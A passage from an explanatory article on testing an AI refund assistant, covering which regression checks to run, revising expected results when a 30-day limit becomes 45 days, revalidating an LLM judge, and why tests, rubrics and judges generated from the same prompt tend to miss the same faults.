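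One of its suggestions could have made the shop's problem worse. To save effort, it proposes running the full suite after a large change, such as a new model provider, and perhaps only a focused part after a minor prompt edit. Deleting one apparently redundant line looks minor, so the shop might have skipped the cases that would have exposed the loss. Because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, the shop would do better to run the quick checks for every rule each time.

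### Rules that change on purpose

If the shop extends its limit from 30 to 45 days, some of its tests become wrong. With the 20 cases for the fifth rule spread evenly from day 31 to day 60, the correct result for ten of them changes from a refusal to a refund. The other ten fall after day 45, so the correct result is still a refusal. Those ten still test the fifth rule, because the superseded policy would allow the refunds.

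It is safer for the policy's owner to revise the expected results first than to save whatever the new version does, because if the new version has a fault, the suite will then count that fault as correct. When the revised suite is run on the old version, exactly ten of these cases should fail. After the change to the assistant, those ten should pass and the others should still pass. Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench use the same logic, accepting a repair only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the rest.

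The checks also need new evidence when the requirements change. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the case where engineers validated their way of judging tests on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed even a little, that validation provides no evidence about the changed requirements. A judge that was good at spotting refunds beyond the old 30-day limit might still reject a day-40 refund that the new limit allows, so the shop has to validate the judge again with labels that follow the new limit.

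### Checks written from the same prompt

Anthropic compares the various methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one layer catches what slips through another. This works only if the layers miss different violations. If three checks each miss 20% of violations, only 0.8% get past all three when the misses are independent, but 20% do when all three miss the same ones.

Checks derived from the same text are likely to miss the same failures. If a model generated the test cases, rubric and reference answers from the shortened prompt, they would probably all omit the deleted rule. They would then be consistent with one another, and might pass the assistant's wrongful refund.

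Experiments on program code show a similar effect. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) had language models write tests after they had written faulty code. The tests often copied the faults and detected only 14% of them, significantly fewer than tests written independently. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a faulty program that used the wrong method to compare two pieces of text. A model shown that program wrote a test that required the wrong result, while a model shown the correct program wrote a test that required the right one. These studies concern code, so the size of the effect may differ for prompts.

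A different judge model would not solve this problem if it received the same incomplete prompt. Husain and Shankar think it is usually fine to use the same model for the application and the judge, provided that the judge agrees with human labels on held-out examples. The shop's labels therefore have to come from someone who works from the refund policy and has not seen the system prompt.
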